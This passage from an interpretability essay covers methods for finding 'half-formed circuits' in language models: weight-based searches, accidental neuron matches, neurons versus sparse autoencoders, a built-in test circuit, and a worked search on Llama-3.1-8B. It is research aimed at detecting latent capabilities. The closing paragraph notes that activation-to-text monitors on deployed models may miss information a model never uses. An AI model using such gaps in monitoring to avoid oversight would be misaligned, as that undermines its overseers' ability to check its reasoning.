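Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the vocabulary scores, and Var_p is their variance when each word counts in proportion to its probability p. If a weight adds an amount a to the score of just one word, with probability p, its effectiveness is ½·a²·p(1 − p). A weight that adds 2 to the score of a word with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of 0.0002. One that adds only 1 to the score of a word with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much.

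The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from the same token. In general, a weight's size was a poor guide to its effectiveness. The typical weight from "IN" was a third as large as the largest one, but 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and removing 85% increased it by 0.1.

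Weights can also mislead about what makes a component fire. One feature fired on line breaks, but its largest positive connections came from token positions, and its connection from the line-break token was weak. A second path, through attention, cancelled the differences between positions, so position contributed a roughly constant amount.

Larger models have far more pairs of neurons in which such accidents can occur. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so there are about 102 billion ways to pair a neuron with one in a later layer. If all their vectors pointed in random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the typical cosine similarity would be 0.016, but nearly 30,000 pairs would still exceed 0.078, five times that level. A strong match found by searching all these pairs is therefore weak evidence that one neuron reads the other's output.

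It is equally hard to prove that a reader is missing. Oskin scored connections between components in the middle layers by describing the writer in terms of the output vocabulary and the reader in terms of its own layer. The scores had a −0.02 correlation with a measure of the real connections, which suggested that the components were not linked. When Oskin described both in terms of the reader's layer, the correlation was 0.28.

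Removing the weights that have the least effect on ordinary text would remove accidental connections, but it would also remove the weak reader in a half-formed circuit, because that reader would have almost no effect either. A better sign of a real connection would be a pattern across related cases. Suppose a model has separate writers for 50 capital cities, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the later neuron for the same city. Any one of these values could easily be chance. But the average of 50 independent random values would typically be only about 0.002 from zero, so an average of 0.01 would be strong evidence that training had begun to connect the writers to the neurons.

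### Using neurons as the units of a search

Any search through the weights also depends on how the researcher divides the model into parts. For several years, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. But the list comes from the extra network, so a feature on it may not function as a unit in the original model, and the list may omit a faint signal.

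Several groups argued in 2026 that neurons are good enough units of analysis. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

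Shone and Dunlap argue that a neuron can look confusing because researchers describe it by the text that makes it fire instead of by what it adds to the residual stream. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

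*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also activate the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

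If this is right, searching for unused information becomes simpler. For the feed-forward layers, the list of neurons that could write the information is fixed and complete, and each neuron's output vector can be read directly from the weights. The search doesn't require training a probe, which might compute the information itself.

Cammarata also gives an example of the opposite mistake, assuming that a later part of the model uses a signal when none does. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car neuron in an image model fed into several dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car signal across the dog neurons for later layers to recover, and this became a standard example of how networks pack features together. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". They had seen the car signal in the dog neurons but had not checked whether the model used it there.

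The neuron argument has been tested less on large searches. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token so that the loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clean description, there would still be a very large number of them to examine.

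The choice of text is another problem. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it matters which prompts researchers use, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Tigges and colleagues also judge which activations matter by how much the loss rises without them. Removing a neuron whose output nothing reads wouldn't raise the loss, so the 2.9% figure shows little about such neurons. Looking only at neurons also leaves out attention heads, which make up much of the read side in many of the circuits described above.

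### A circuit with a known answer

Researchers could test all these methods on a circuit they had built themselves. Oskin built one in the 12-layer model by adding an attention head that marks a chosen token and, two layers later, a neuron that reads the mark. Together they produce a new behaviour only where the chosen token has occurred earlier in the text. The mark uses a random direction in the residual stream. The model uses only about a quarter of the stream's width, so nothing else in it is set up to read that direction.

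Without the added neuron, this would be a half-formed circuit by construction. A probe trained to recognise whether the chosen token had occurred earlier might find the mark, but it could also succeed by using information the model already had. The J-lens should show almost nothing. A natural language autoencoder might mention the mark if the mark were strong enough, and a search of the weights should find only accidental connections.

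One group could prepare several versions of the model, and another could try to tell them apart. The neuron would be missing in one version, present but too weak to matter in another, and missing along with the head in a third. This would measure how often a method misses a known writer and how often it reports a reader that isn't there. Researchers can't measure either rate in an ordinary model because they don't have a complete list of its circuits.

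The test would be easier than a real search in one respect. A random direction has little interference from the rest of the model, while a writer that training built for another task probably shares its directions with many readers. Oskin also controlled one of the model's own neurons from two layers earlier, with 86% of the effect passing through that neuron, so the method isn't limited to added parts.

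Such tests should use a model that works well. Three of Oskin's eight training runs produced noticeably worse models, and in those three the weights were a better guide than usual to what makes a neuron fire. Clear results may therefore come from a model with less in it to find.

### One search from start to finish

Most of the steps in a search for a half-formed circuit have been demonstrated separately:

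| Step | Demonstrated so far? |
|---|---|
| List the information that the model writes | Yes, for many features and neurons, but nobody knows how much the lists omit |
| Look for readers in the weights | Yes, but with many accidental connections |
| Check whether writer and reader are active together | Yes, over millions of tokens in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Change the information and observe the output | Yes, in many models |
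| Train a small reader and test it on new data | Only in part, and for tasks that researchers had chosen in advance |
| Carry out all five steps on information with no known use | Apparently not |

Suppose a researcher applies these steps to how Llama-3.1-8B handles computer programs. The researcher runs the model on several thousand short functions and finds a neuron in layer 16 that fires on loops that run one step too far. The model may have computed that the loop runs too far, or the neuron may respond to a symbol that often appears in faulty loops. To test this, the researcher writes pairs of loops that use the same symbols, correctly in one and wrongly in the other, and checks whether the neuron still distinguishes them. The researcher also probes the model's early layers and an untrained copy for comparison.

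Next, the researcher compares the neuron's output vector with the input vectors of the 229,376 neurons in later layers, and with the weights that determine what later attention heads attend to and copy. The closest neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.07. About one neuron in a set of this size would match that well by chance, so the match isn't evidence that a later neuron uses the output. Weights do give some information about use, however. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

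The researcher then checks whether the writer and its best match ever fire on the same text. Anthropic's researchers found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose two features were never active together in millions of tokens, and suspected these were interference. If the two neurons never fire together, the connection is probably an accident, but the right text may be rare, so the researcher could use the approach of Tigges and colleagues to write text that activates both strongly. If the neurons are active at different positions, the researcher also has to look for an attention head that could connect them.

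The fourth step is to swap the neuron's activation between correct and faulty functions while the model answers questions about errors, continues the code, predicts the result and suggests changes. If none of the outputs changes, the neuron is a good candidate for an unused mechanism. If the output changes only when the model continues the code, the model uses the neuron for that task, and the circuit may be half-formed only for questions about errors.

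Amplifying the neuron's output could reveal a component that reads it only weakly, but a response at 50 times the normal strength may have nothing to do with what the signal means at its normal strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but produce an unrelated one when added together. The researcher should test several strengths and count a response as evidence of a reader only if it differs between faulty and correct loops.

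The last step is to supply a reader. The researcher asks "Does this loop run too far?" and adds the following amount to the score for "Yes":

added score = s · (m − b)

Here m is the neuron's highest activation in the function, and training adjusts only the strength s and the threshold b. Taking the maximum is hard-coded, so the reader doesn't have to learn which position to read from, as an attention head would. If m is usually near 6 for faulty loops and near 1 for correct ones, a threshold of 3.5 would separate them.

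The researcher trains these two numbers on 100 functions and tests the result on functions in a programming language that wasn't used in the search. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 85%. At about 4 bits per parameter, the two numbers can hold 8 bits, and choosing one neuron out of about 460,000 adds at most 19 more. The total of 27 bits is far less than the 296 needed to write Euclid's method in Python. The reader is therefore very unlikely to contain a procedure for recognising faulty loops, so the model must already compute most of what is needed to recognise them. As a final check, the researcher swaps the neuron's activation between functions, which should now reverse the answers.

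A failed search would be much harder to interpret, because the information may be spread over several neurons, an attention head may write it, or reading it may take more than comparing one number with a threshold. A larger reader could handle these cases but would also be more likely to supply the ability itself.

The example also assumes the researcher knew which question to ask. The same neuron could help with other tasks, and a researcher without a subject in mind would need to try a reader for every possible use of every writer. That isn't feasible for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a researcher would realistically start with one dangerous subject, list the intermediate results a capable person would need, and look for those. This search would miss any useful information the researcher hadn't thought to include.

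The leading interpretability teams no longer concentrate on describing models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses tools that do this in monitors that run on its deployed models. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. They are mainly meant to catch reasoning that influences what a model does, so even a reliable monitor might not report information that the model never uses.
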